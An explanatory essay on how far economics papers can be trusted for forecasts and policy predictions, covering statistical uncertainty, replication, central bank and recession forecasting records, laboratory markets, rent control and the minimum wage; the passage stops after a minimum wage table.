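# How reliable economics papers are for prediction, and how to check their empirical claims

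## What it means to use an economics paper to predict something

Economics papers are research articles about how people, firms and governments make choices, and how those choices affect prices, incomes and jobs. Central banks, ministries, charities and investors use them to predict economic growth, the effects of a new tax or the results of a social programme. How much to trust such a prediction depends on what kind it is, and on several things that can go wrong between the researchers' data and the reader's decision.

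Suppose researchers report that a job-training programme raised participants' earnings by 10%, and a city government wants to use their paper to predict how much the same programme would raise its residents' earnings. If 1,000 residents enrol who would otherwise earn $20,000 a year each, and the 10% holds for them too, their combined earnings will rise by $2 million a year. It is hard to know whether the 10% was right for the original participants and whether it will be right for the new ones.

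### Forecasts, conditional predictions and transfers

Prediction can mean several things in economics. An unconditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen, such as next year's inflation rate. A conditional prediction is about what will happen if something else does, such as the effect of a tariff if a government imposes one. Transfer, which economists also call external validity, means using a result from one setting to predict what will happen in another.

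These kinds of prediction overlap. The city wants a conditional prediction (what will happen to earnings if it runs the programme) and hopes to get it by transfer, from an effect that researchers measured elsewhere. It could also try to get one from theory, without any measured effect of training. In *Econometric Causality* (2008), the economist James Heckman similarly divides policy questions into what a past intervention did, what it would do in another environment, and what an untried intervention would do. His list leaves out unconditional forecasts because all three questions are about the effect of an intervention.

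Being good at one of these tasks does not make someone good at the others. A doctor may know what a drug does without being able to say when a patient will next fall ill. To forecast the illness, the doctor would need to foresee every infection, accident and bad habit that might contribute to it, but to know what the drug does, the doctor needs to understand only one cause. Economic output next year likewise depends on oil prices, foreign demand, government spending, interest rates and much else. An economist can be roughly right about the effect of interest rates and still get next year's growth wrong because oil prices changed unexpectedly.

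A correct conditional prediction can make an unconditional one fail by prompting people to act. An essay on the economics site Econlib (2016) compares economists with civil engineers who warn that an overpass will probably collapse within twelve months unless someone repairs it. Other engineers then prop it up, and it stands. Anyone who ignored the condition and scored the warning as a forecast of collapse would mark it wrong. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also gives a bad forecaster an excuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repair.

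A relationship can also be useful for forecasting without showing what a policy change would do. In Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane gives the example of the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Its slope is a good signal of coming recessions, but a government could not change the recession by forcing the slope to change. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* recounts a broader version of this point, which the economist Robert Lucas made against the large statistical models of the 1960s and 1970s. Economists had estimated the relationships in those models using data from one policy regime. The relationships could help with forecasting while that regime lasted. Once policy changed, people would behave differently and the relationships would shift, so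 the models could not show the effects of the change.

Understanding an event well may also lead economists to expect that they cannot forecast it. Cochrane's example is a bank run. If depositors knew a run was coming tomorrow, they would take their money out today.

Even if the researchers measured perfectly what the course did for its participants in a town short of welders, the result may not transfer to the city if the city has plenty of welders. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that showing a treatment worked in one place does not by itself guarantee that it will work in another.

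Conditional predictions also differ in whether they give the size of an effect or only its direction. Cochrane thinks that economists know the direction of the effects of minimum wages, taxes and tariffs, but that estimating their size is a lot harder. This is his judgement, and he doesn't support it with a count of correct and incorrect predictions. Knowing only that training raises earnings is of little use to the city, which has to compare the gain with the cost.

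### The main kinds of paper

Feng, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 5,589 papers that 27 top economics journals published from 2014 to 2018, and counted 3,125 of them (56%) as empirical, meaning that they analyse data. Economists use data in quite different ways, however.

In a theory paper, economists start from assumptions about what people want and what limits them, and work out what follows. They need no data for this, and the conclusion is only as good a guide to the world as the assumptions are.

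A forecasting model extends patterns in past data into the future. Its users do not need to know why the patterns exist, as long as the patterns continue.

Economists use structural models, which derive behaviour from stated goals and constraints, to simulate policies that haven't been tried. James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a place where students have never paid tuition, so nobody can observe how they respond to it. If students there face other costs that vary, economists can estimate the response to those costs and use it to predict the response to tuition. The prediction depends on the assumption that a dollar of tuition affects students in the same way as a dollar of those other costs.

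In an observational study, researchers analyse data on things that happened without their intervention. For the training programme, they might use tax records to compare people who enrolled with similar people who did not. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers.

Measuring the effect of a policy already in place, by experiment or otherwise, usually requires fewer assumptions than building a structural model. Heckman and Vytlacil point out that this is because the question is narrower. Forecasting the policy's effects somewhere new, or the effects of a different policy, requires assumptions much like those of a structural model.

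Different purposes also call for different tests. Olivier Blanchard (2018) argues that economists need different kinds of models of the whole economy for different purposes, including policy models and forecasting models. In an extract in Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts* (2017), he judges a policy model by whether it fits the data and captures the effects of past policies, and a forecasting model only by whether it gives the best forecasts.

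### What the numbers in a paper mean

Suppose the 10% figure came from a randomised experiment on 900 people, in which 450 took the course and 450 were in a control group that got no training. A year later the control group earns $20,000 on average and the trained group earns $22,000. The effect size is the difference, $2,000 or 10%.

Some of that difference may be luck. The draw might have put a few more ambitious or healthier people on the course. Deaton and Cartwright split the measured difference into two parts:

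*difference between the groups = average effect of the course + chance imbalance in everything else that affects earnings*

Random assignment makes the imbalance zero on average, over many imaginary repeats of the draw. It does not make the imbalance zero in the one draw that took place. The standard error is an estimate of how far luck of this kind typically pushes the result from the truth. It shrinks as the study grows. If earnings in each group have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $12,000, the standard error is

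12,000 × √(1/450 + 1/450) = $800.

A common rule of thumb is to take a range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Ranges built this way contain the true effect in about 95 studies out of 100, provided the studies' other assumptions hold. Here the range runs from roughly $430 to $3,570, or from 2% to 18% of earnings, so the "ten per cent" in the paper's abstract is much less precise than it looks.

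*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model usually includes a "null hypothesis", here that the course has no effect. The estimate of $2,000 is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. If the course had no effect, about 12 in 1,000 studies would find a gap of $2,000 or more in either direction.

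Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which in this study requires a gap of about $1,570. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against several ways of reading too much into this label. The p-value of 0.012 does not mean that there is a 1.2% chance that the course is useless, and it does not measure how much the course helps. With 90,000 participants instead of 900, the standard error would fall to $80, and a gain of only $200, or 1%, would have the same p-value.

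If the course has to raise earnings by $1,200 a year to be worth its cost, the city wants to know how likely the gain is to exceed $1,200. The range above includes both smaller and larger gains. Guido Imbens (2021) argues more generally in *Statistical Significance, p-Values, and the Reporting of Uncertainty* that p-values often don't answer the question of primary interest.

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect has a given true size. If the course really raises earnings by $1,000, or 5%, the study of 900 people has a power of only about 24%, so it would miss the effect about three times out of four. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,500 people. Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. In the smaller study, an estimated gain must be at least $1,570 to be significant, which is 57% more than the true $1,000. Statisticians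 call this the winner's curse.

### From the paper to the prediction

Researchers use several words for a result that "holds up", and not always in the same sense. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, define them as follows:

- A claim is computationally reproducible, or reproducible for short, if other people can obtain its results again from the data and protocols of the original study. In practice that means running the original code on the original data.
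- A claim is robust if its results survive other reasonable analytical decisions on the same data. For the training study, someone might leave out the few highest earners, or count people with no job as earning zero.
- A claim is replicable if its results recur in new data, for example from another 900 people.

*A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson, 2023) distinguishes replications that use new data from the same population, a similar one or a different one. The distinction matters when a replication fails. If researchers repeat the training study in the same town and find no effect, either study may have been a fluke, or the town may have changed since the original. If they repeat it in another country and find no effect, the original may still have been correct about the people in it, because the replication also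 tests whether the effect carries over to a different population.

Between the paper and the city's prediction there are, then, five questions:

1. Was the result computed correctly?
2. Is it robust to other reasonable analyses?
3. Would it recur in new data?
4. Is it causal, so that the course itself raised earnings?
5. Does it transfer to this city?

A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the next. Checking the computation also takes more than reproducing the results because, as Brodeur and colleagues note, other researchers can reproduce every table exactly even when the code contains mistakes. If the code swaps the labels of the trained and untrained groups, it will produce the same wrong answer every time. Correct code may still give 10% only because the researchers happened to choose one definition of earnings. And an estimate that barely changes under any definition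 may reflect a lucky draw of participants, because every reanalysis uses the same people.

Repeating a study doesn't help establish causality if each repetition has the same bias. Suppose the study was observational, and the people who enrolled were more determined to find work than those who did not. They would have earned more even without the course. Researchers could find the same 10% gap in town after town, with flawless code, and the course might still have no effect on earnings. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. A design such as a lottery for places would help, because it separates the effect of the course from the effect of determination.

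Even then, the lottery shows only what happened to the people in it. Deaton and Cartwright say that a chain of evidence is only as strong as its weakest link, and they complain that researchers take far more care to establish effects than to justify applying them elsewhere. They also object to treating a result as something that either transfers to a new setting or doesn't. The city might have good reason to expect a gain of 4%, for example because its residents already have some of the skills the course teaches, and the original study would still have helped it reach that figure.

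A prediction may be less reliable than the least certain of the five answers it depends on. If each question had an 80% chance of a yes, given a yes to all those before it, the chance of five yeses would be about 33%.

Not every user needs all five. The city's treasurer, who only wants to forecast next year's tax receipts, can use any pattern that persists, whether or not it is causal. If enrolment in training courses tends to rise a year before receipts do, the treasurer can use enrolment to forecast receipts, but the pattern would be a poor reason to pay for more courses because it may not be causal.

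## How well economists forecast growth, recessions, inflation and markets

Economic forecasts are almost always off by some amount, so they are worth having only if a cruder method would have been further off. Economists have beaten crude methods at some tasks, such as forecasting inflation a year ahead, but have mostly failed to do so at others, including forecasting exchange rates and predicting recessions a year ahead.

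### How to score a forecast

Economists often summarise a forecaster's errors with the root mean squared error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The result is roughly the size of a typical miss, but squaring gives large misses extra weight. If a forecaster misses inflation by 1, 1 and 4 percentage points in three years, the average miss is 2 points and the RMSE is √6, or about 2.4.

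An RMSE of 2.4 would be very good in a country where inflation swings between 5% and 50%, and poor in one where it stays near 2%. To allow for this, economists compare the forecaster with a benchmark forecast, a simple rule such as "inflation will stay where it is now", and calculate the forecaster's skill:

*skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the benchmark)*

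A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the benchmark scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with a forecast of "no change". For forecasts one year ahead in 2014–18, the paper's figures imply a mean squared error of about 1.12 for the Bank and 2.37 for "no change", so the Bank's skill was 1 − 1.12/2.37 = 0.53. In 2019–23, which included the pandemic and the inflation that followed, the mean squared errors were about 11.4 and 17.7, and the skill was 0.36. The Bank's typical error roughly tripled, from 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points, but the Bank kept much of its advantage because "no change" also became far less accurate.

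The score also depends on the benchmark. Compared with an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent values, the Bank's skill in 2019–23 was about 0.25 one year ahead and slightly below zero two and three years ahead. Five years of quarterly forecasts is also a small sample. Coroneo found that whether the Bank's advantage in those years was statistically significant depended on how the test penalised errors of different sizes and directions.

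Skill measures accuracy, meaning how close forecasts come to the outcome. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) also assesses whether forecasts are unbiased and efficient. A forecast is unbiased if it is as likely to be too low as too high, and efficient if the forecaster made good use of the information available at the time. For example, lowering a growth forecast by 0.2 points every month for a year is inefficient, because the later cuts could have been predicted from the earlier ones. A large error may be bad luck, but a forecaster could in principle have corrected a lasting bias or a predictable series of revisions.

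### Recessions

Forecasters have rarely predicted recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studied forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The forecasts came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and from the firm Consensus Economics, which averages private forecasts. The paper counted a recession whenever output fell over a full year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%).

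| When forecasters made the private forecasts | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Right in total (of 1,306) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 1,150 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 1,149 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 1,210 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 1,238 |
| Benchmark: "never a recession" | 0 | 0 | 1,153 |

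In April of the year before the one being forecast, the consensus of private forecasters was right in 1,150 cases about whether there would be a recession. Always predicting no recession would have been right in 1,153. That October, the consensus was still right less often than this rule. By October of the recession year, it had predicted 118 of the 153 recessions, but most of the year was over by then.

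The comparison is a little harsh. When the consensus forecast from April of the year before predicted a recession, it was right 5 times out of 13, much better than the 12% expected from picking years at random. Forecasters can also predict positive growth while thinking a recession is possible. Someone who sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3% should forecast average growth of 1.5%, and would be counted as having missed the recession if it came.

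The errors are also large. In recession years, growth was on average 5.9 percentage points below the consensus forecast from the previous April, and 2 points below the one from April of the recession year itself. Part of the gap comes from how An and colleagues chose the years, because recession years are the ones with bad surprises and even an ideal forecaster would look too optimistic in them.

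The 153 recessions are also not separate tests, since 40 of them happened in 2009, after the global financial crisis. But the crisis doesn't explain the poor record, because consensus forecasts made in April of the previous year missed all 70 recessions before 2008 and 78 of the 83 from 2008 onwards. The IMF did little better. It missed 147 of the 153 at the same stage, and its errors had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those of the private forecasters.

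A fairer test uses all years, good and bad. If forecasters make full use of new information, their last revision should not help predict their next one. An and colleagues compared revisions between April and October of the forecast year with revisions in the six months before April. For every point the consensus moved in the earlier period, it moved on average another 0.35 points in the same direction in the later one. Averaging may explain some of this, because when forecasters pick up different pieces of news, the average moves gradually even if each of them reacts sensibly. But the IMF publishes a single forecast, and its revisions were predictable too, at 0.21 points for every point. In recession years the pattern was weaker, and An and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. Forecasters revised faster in those years, but still not by enough.

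An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation and do not choose between them. Forecasters may lack the information or the models to see a recession coming. They may have poor incentives, if wrongly predicting a recession damages a reputation more than correctly predicting one improves it. Or they may be slow to accept news that contradicts what they already believe. In years of unusually fast growth, the consensus was still about 1.5 points too low in December. Forecasters have no obvious reason to be afraid of predicting a boom, so this counts somewhat against the incentive explanation. Leaving out recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference, so the errors aren't confined to sudden crises.

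Forecasters have also predicted recessions that did not come. In October 2022 a Bloomberg headline put the chance of a US recession at 100%, and the consensus among economists was that one would begin in 2023, but the economy kept growing. Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib in October 2023 that economists had failed to forecast any recent US recession, and that the one they did forecast had not happened. One false alarm is weak evidence, but it shows that forecasters do not always err towards optimism.

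### Inflation

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after it had badly underestimated inflation. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and private forecasters. The table gives some of the root mean squared errors (RMSEs) of their forecasts of inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

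| Forecaster | Inflation in | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | UK | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside consensus | UK | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | Euro area | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The comparison between countries is rough, because rising gas prices hit Europe harder than Canada. The first two rows are a better comparison, since both concern the same inflation rate. The Bank and the private forecasters made errors of almost the same size, and the correlation between their errors was 0.97. This suggests the Bank was not unusually incompetent. It also means agreement among forecasters was no sign that they were right.

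The Bank's published forecasts are conditional predictions. Its staff take as given the interest rates that financial markets expect, the government's announced tax and spending plans, and paths for energy prices and the exchange rate. These assumptions can differ from what the Bank's policymakers expect. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment partly because, by convention, it had to assume that the furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, would soon end. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did.

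Something similar happened in November 2022, when the Bank forecast a mild but long recession that never came. The forecast assumed the interest rates that markets expected, which were probably higher than the Bank's policymakers expected. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, so this assumption made the forecast recession worse. The Bank's governor said at the time that the recession would be much shallower with constant interest rates, and that the policymakers' own view was closer to constant rates.

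The interest-rate assumption can't be the whole explanation, however, because the Bank of England raised its rate to 5.25% by August 2023 and the long recession still didn't happen. The Bank now also points to gas prices, which fell faster than it had assumed, and to government help with energy bills. It thinks its models exaggerated how much expensive energy reduces output, which would have made the forecast too gloomy even if the Bank had known what gas would cost.

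The Bank's evaluation of January 2026 responded to Bernanke's recommendation that it study its errors more systematically. Bank staff compared its forecasts for 2015–25 with those from an autoregression, a larger statistical model, the average of outside forecasters, and COMPASS, the Bank's main structural forecasting model, run without the staff's adjustments. They concluded that none of these would have been more accurate than the Bank's forecasts. For inflation one year ahead, the root mean squared error was about 20% larger for the autoregression than for the Bank, and about 10% larger for the average of outside forecasters.

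The autoregression, however, was better than the Bank at forecasting unemployment up to a year ahead. COMPASS on its own also had an RMSE about 10% smaller than the Bank's for inflation two and three years ahead. That result may overstate COMPASS's accuracy, because the Bank tested the version it adopted in 2025, after improving the model's treatment of energy in light of the crisis.

The Bank also evaluated its own forecasts, although it has published the code and data, and it compared them only with the alternatives it tried. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the evaluation, mentions work by Jennifer Castle and colleagues on detecting breaks in economic trends from recent forecast errors. Castle and colleagues found that forecasts adjusted using this method could have been more accurate than the Bank's during the post-pandemic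 inflation.

The Bank's worst error came from its August 2021 forecast. It expected inflation to peak at 4% at the end of that year. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Wholesale gas prices had risen by over 600%, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Using their current model, Bank staff found that putting in the actual energy prices accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 points.

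Prices of other traded goods explain most of the rest. Bank staff estimate that unexpectedly high export prices abroad would have added almost 1 point if firms had passed on the increases as the Bank usually assumes, and that they added about 2 more because firms passed them on faster and more fully. The Bank could not have been expected to foresee the war, but the extra 2 points are harder to blame on outside events because they came from how British prices responded to costs, which the models are supposed to describe.

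After the peak, the Bank repeatedly underestimated how long high inflation would last. Its forecasts from August 2021 onwards were too low two years ahead, on average by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Errors in the paths it assumed for energy prices and the other inputs explain little of this. Energy prices fell faster than assumed for part of the period, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The Bank thinks an important cause was that higher prices led workers to seek higher pay, which led firms to raise prices again. In one of its models, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

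The structure of COMPASS may also have contributed. As Bernanke describes it, the model assumes that people fully trust the central bank to meet its 2% target, so inflation always returns to 2% eventually. This reasonably describes what the Bank is trying to achieve, but it is a risky assumption for forecasting when people might be losing that trust.

### Exchange rates, shares and interest rates

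A forecast of no change is especially hard to beat in financial markets. If traders knew that the pound would be worth 5% more next month, they would buy it now, and most of the rise would happen today.

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, published by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff in 1983, became the classic test of exchange rate forecasting. It took the leading theories of the time, which explained exchange rates by variables such as money supplies, interest rates and output, and used them to forecast the dollar against the German mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead. Forecasting no change in the exchange rate did about as well as any model or better, even though the models were given the actual later values of those variables. The estimated relationships themselves were therefore of little use outside the period used to estimate them.

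Later economists have sometimes predicted exchange rates better than a forecast of "no change", but not reliably. Barbara Rossi's 2013 survey, *Exchange Rate Predictability*, concludes that whether a model beats that benchmark depends on the variables, countries and period, how far ahead it forecasts, and the statistical test used. Few models that beat the benchmark do so for long. If researchers try enough combinations, some will beat it by luck.

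Economists have looked for characteristics of companies that predict which shares will earn higher returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 such predictors from published papers. For each one, they measured the returns from buying the shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against those with the lowest. Compared with the period covered by the original studies, average returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

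McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical accident, including the effect of journals preferring striking results (publication bias). They attribute the further decline to investors who read the papers and traded on them. If they are right, many of the papers described past returns correctly but became less useful for prediction after publication.

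Researchers disagree about how many of the predictors were real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reduced the influence of very small companies and reported in 2020 that 65% of 452 predictors then failed an ordinary significance test. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann followed the original methods more closely in 2022. Among 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, 98% were significant again. These results are compatible if many of the returns came from tiny companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. In a 2020 study of 39 countries, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. If most of the original findings had been accidents, returns should have fallen elsewhere too.

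Market prices can be very hard to beat as forecasts and still be very inaccurate. In August 2021, they implied that the Bank of England would raise its interest rate by 0.45 percentage points over the forecast period, but the Bank raised it by 5.15 points within about two years. Coroneo notes the opposite error in 2010–11, when market prices implied increases that did not happen.

### Whether unpredictable shocks excuse the errors

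Economists usually defend this record by arguing that the large errors came from shocks nobody could have foreseen, that good theory implies such shocks are unpredictable, and that governments and central banks prevent the recessions they can see coming. If they are right, poor forecasts are not much evidence against economics.

Some of the largest errors came from shocks. In 2020 and early 2021 the RMSE of growth forecasts one year ahead was 12.95 points for the Bank of England, up from 0.85 in 2015–19, and 12.85 for outside forecasters. Economists cannot be expected to forecast a new virus. The inflation of 2022 is a mixed case, as the Bank's own breakdown of the error shows. Some economists would blame the forecasters more. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses by UK economists, Aikman and Barwell report an unnamed colleague's view that the jump in inflation "reflected economic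 judgements about the state of the economy", including the effects of the Bank's bond purchases. The colleague doesn't estimate how much of the jump those judgements explain.

The argument that theory implies unpredictability is strong for some forecasts, such as those of exchange rates and share prices, because traders profit from predictable changes until they disappear. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that standard theories can imply nearly unpredictable exchange rates when the rate depends mostly on expectations about the distant future. If so, Meese and Rogoff's finding that exchange-rate models failed to beat a forecast of "no change" does not refute the theories. It doesn't support them either, since a theory with no connection to exchange rates would also fail to beat that forecast.

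The argument is much weaker for output, wages and consumer prices. Investors who expect a share price to fall can sell the share, which pushes the price down immediately, but they can't do this with GDP. Wages and many prices also change slowly, which makes them partly predictable. For 2015–25, the Bank of England reports a root mean square error of only 0.2 percentage points for forecasts of current-quarter inflation, compared with 2.4 points for forecasts a year ahead. Cochrane's example of a bank run is more like the case of share prices.

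Sumner argues on Econlib that if the Federal Reserve could have predicted a recession, it would in most cases have prevented it. The forecast would then turn out wrong because the Fed acted on it. If policymakers often prevented recessions that economists had publicly forecast, there should be many false alarms. In An and colleagues' data, forecasts made in April of the year before produced only 8 false alarms in 1,153 years without a recession.

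Sumner's argument could still hold, because forecasters may expect the central bank to act and so never publish a forecast of a recession. The only recessions left would be those that neither the forecasters nor the central bank saw in time. This probably explains part of the record, at least in countries whose central banks can respond quickly. It is a poor explanation for Greece, where output fell every year from 2008 to 2013 and the government could not cut interest rates because the country used the euro. It also fits the American false alarm poorly, because the Federal Reserve was trying to bring inflation down and kept raising interest rates after economists had predicted the recession.

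A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If firms read that a recession is coming and cancel investments, a recession becomes more likely. Bernanke warns that misunderstood forecasts may create unwarranted pessimism or optimism that changes how people behave. So people's responses to forecasts do not by themselves explain errors in one direction.

Forecasters who think shocks are unpredictable should still be able to say how large they tend to be. For years the Bank of England published fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes around the central forecast. Bernanke found that policymakers adjusted the width and tilt of these ranges with little basis in data, and he recommended replacing the charts with a discussion of past errors and a few alternative scenarios. Coroneo would keep some form of probability forecast alongside the scenarios. David Aikman, in his contribution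 to the responses he edited with Barwell, points out that people could check whether outcomes fell within the fan charts' ranges as often as they should. It's unclear how anyone would check a scenario in the same way.

Forecasters can therefore reasonably blame unpredictable shocks for missing the pandemic or the war, but less reasonably for repeated errors in the same direction. If they were using their information well, shocks would push the outcome above the forecast about as often as below it over a long enough period. The Bank of England overestimated unemployment on average at every horizon it tested in 2015–25, and an internal review in 2015 had already found bias in its unemployment forecasts. The Bank also overestimated wage growth before the pandemic and underestimated it afterwards.

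A few large shocks in the same direction can make good forecasts look biased, so a short run of errors is weak evidence of bias. The simple autoregression underestimated inflation in 2022–25 by about as much as the Bank did, which suggests that much of that bias came from the shocks. The Bank's analysis of the period since August 2021 also included only five forecasts made three years ahead. The unemployment errors are harder to explain this way because they started well before the pandemic.

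Slow revision is even harder to blame on shocks. A shock may explain why forecasters were wrong in April, but it doesn't explain why their revisions by April help to predict their revisions by October. Bernanke criticises the Bank's habit of starting from its previous forecast and making small changes, because this can hide that the economy has changed or that the model is wrong. Forecasters can decide how quickly they respond to shocks, even though shocks will always cause some errors.

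## What basic economic theory predicts, and whether unrealistic assumptions matter

Economists' poor record on recessions is weak evidence against the theory in introductory textbooks, because that theory mostly predicts what will happen under given conditions. It starts from the idea that people respond to prices and incentives. If something becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and firms want to sell more. In a competitive market, where no buyer or seller is big enough to set the price, the price should therefore move towards the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. If a government caps the price below that level, buyers will want more than sellers offer, causing a shortage.

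These predictions give the direction of a change but not its size. If a tax raises the price of cigarettes by 10%, theory implies that people will buy fewer. Whether sales fall by 2% or by 10% depends on the elasticity of demand (the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price), which economists have to estimate from data. Sometimes theory doesn't even predict the direction. A higher wage gives people a reason to work more, because they give up more pay for each hour off, but also a reason to work less, because they can earn the same income in fewer hours.

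### Pattern predictions

Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), argued that economists can often make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general features of an outcome but not its individual parts. Prices depend on what millions of people know and want, and no observer can collect all of that information. Hayek compared this to watching a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what sort of moves to expect, but to predict the result, the spectator would also need to know the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment.

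Hayek insisted that evidence can still refute a pattern prediction. He blamed unemployment on wages that did not match supply and demand, and accepted that he would be wrong if a general rise in wages, with the money supply constant, was not followed by unemployment.

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg agrees that economists make predictions of this sort, which he calls generic, but doubts that they are good enough. In *Are generic predictions enough?* (1989), he accepted that they are probably a necessary step towards quantitative predictions, but complained that economics seemed stuck at that step. Scientists are supposed to make their predictions more precise by learning from earlier failures, but in *Economics--Mathematical Politics or Science of Diminishing Returns?* (1994), he argued that economists could predict specific events no better than in Adam Smith's time.

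A reply on the political science site Good Authority argues that Rosenberg and other critics rely too much on stock market crashes, which theory implies should be unpredictable. It adds that the same theory predicts prices and quantities in ordinary markets reasonably well. The point about crashes is fair, but the reply doesn't answer the complaint about progress, since supply and demand are old ideas. Experiments in which economists predicted an exact price are better evidence against Rosenberg.

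### Laboratory markets

The economist Vernon Smith published the first well-known experiments of this kind in 1962. In one of them, 11 students acted as buyers and 11 as sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer had a card with the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller had a card with the lowest price they could accept. Both sets of limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone could accept. This is called a double auction.

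Six buyers could pay $2.00 or more and six sellers could accept $2.00 or less, so theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from about 12% to 3.5%.

Other people have repeated the experiment many times. Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* describes a study of records from MobLab, a platform on which university and school teachers run economics experiments in class. The study covered 2,000 classroom markets with over 9,000 rounds of trading. In an average round, prices began about 15% above the equilibrium and ended about 2% above it. Students captured on average 82% of the possible gains from trade, but the standard deviation across rounds was 26 percentage points, so some rounds went badly, and Caltech's statement that the economists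 "always got the same results" is too strong. Most students were not paid according to their choices, and most classes played only one or two rounds, both of which may have made the results worse.

*Efficiency in Markets* reports on classes in Prague where 121 students from 26 countries traded in Smith's double auction, with and without price controls. The expected outcomes appeared there too.

Economists made these specific predictions without first fitting the theory to anyone's behaviour. They could do so because the experimenter had written the numbers on the cards. Hayek thought no observer could have the equivalent information about a real market.

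The goods were also simple, since every buyer knew what a unit was worth. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams used a double auction for shares that paid dividends for a fixed number of rounds. Prices often rose far above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed, at least until the traders gained experience. So the theory's success in predicting prices for goods people buy to use is limited evidence that it can predict prices for things they buy to resell.

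### Rent control

Outside the laboratory, economists usually have to test the direction of an effect and estimate its size afterwards. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian did this for rent control in San Francisco in a 2019 paper. In 1994 the city's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. The economists compared these buildings with similar ones built in the 1980s, which stayed exempt.

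Many tenants in the newly controlled buildings clearly benefited, since they became more likely to stay at their address. Their landlords reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, either by selling to people who would live there or by redeveloping. Diamond and her colleagues estimated that the lost housing raised rents across the city by about 5%. The 5% figure is less certain than the 15% because it comes from a model of the housing market rather than from comparing the buildings.

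Theory correctly predicted that landlords would supply less, but nobody could have derived the 15% from it. San Francisco's rent control also differs somewhat from the textbook price ceiling, because landlords can raise the rent to the market level when a tenant leaves. The study is good evidence that landlords respond to incentives, but weaker evidence about shortages. In a 2024 review of more than a hundred studies of rent control, Konstantin Kholodilin found that most that measured rental housing supply reported a reduction.

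### The minimum wage

For the minimum wage, two standard models predict effects in opposite directions. Suppose that to attract *n* workers in a town, employers must pay an hourly wage of $10 plus 10 cents for each worker, and that the *n*th worker's output is worth $25 an hour minus 10 cents for each worker:

*wage needed = 10 + 0.10n*  
*value of the last worker's output = 25 − 0.10n*

If many employers compete, they hire until the wage equals the value of what the last worker produces, at 75 workers and $17.50 an hour. A single employer hires only 50 workers, at $15. To get a 51st, it would have to pay that worker $15.10 and give the other 50 a raise of 10 cents each. This would cost it an extra $20.10 an hour, but the added output would be worth only $19.90.

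| Minimum wage | Workers hired by many competing employers | Workers hired by a single employer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 |
| $17 | 75 | 70 |
| $19 | 60 | 60 |
| $21 | 40 | 40 |

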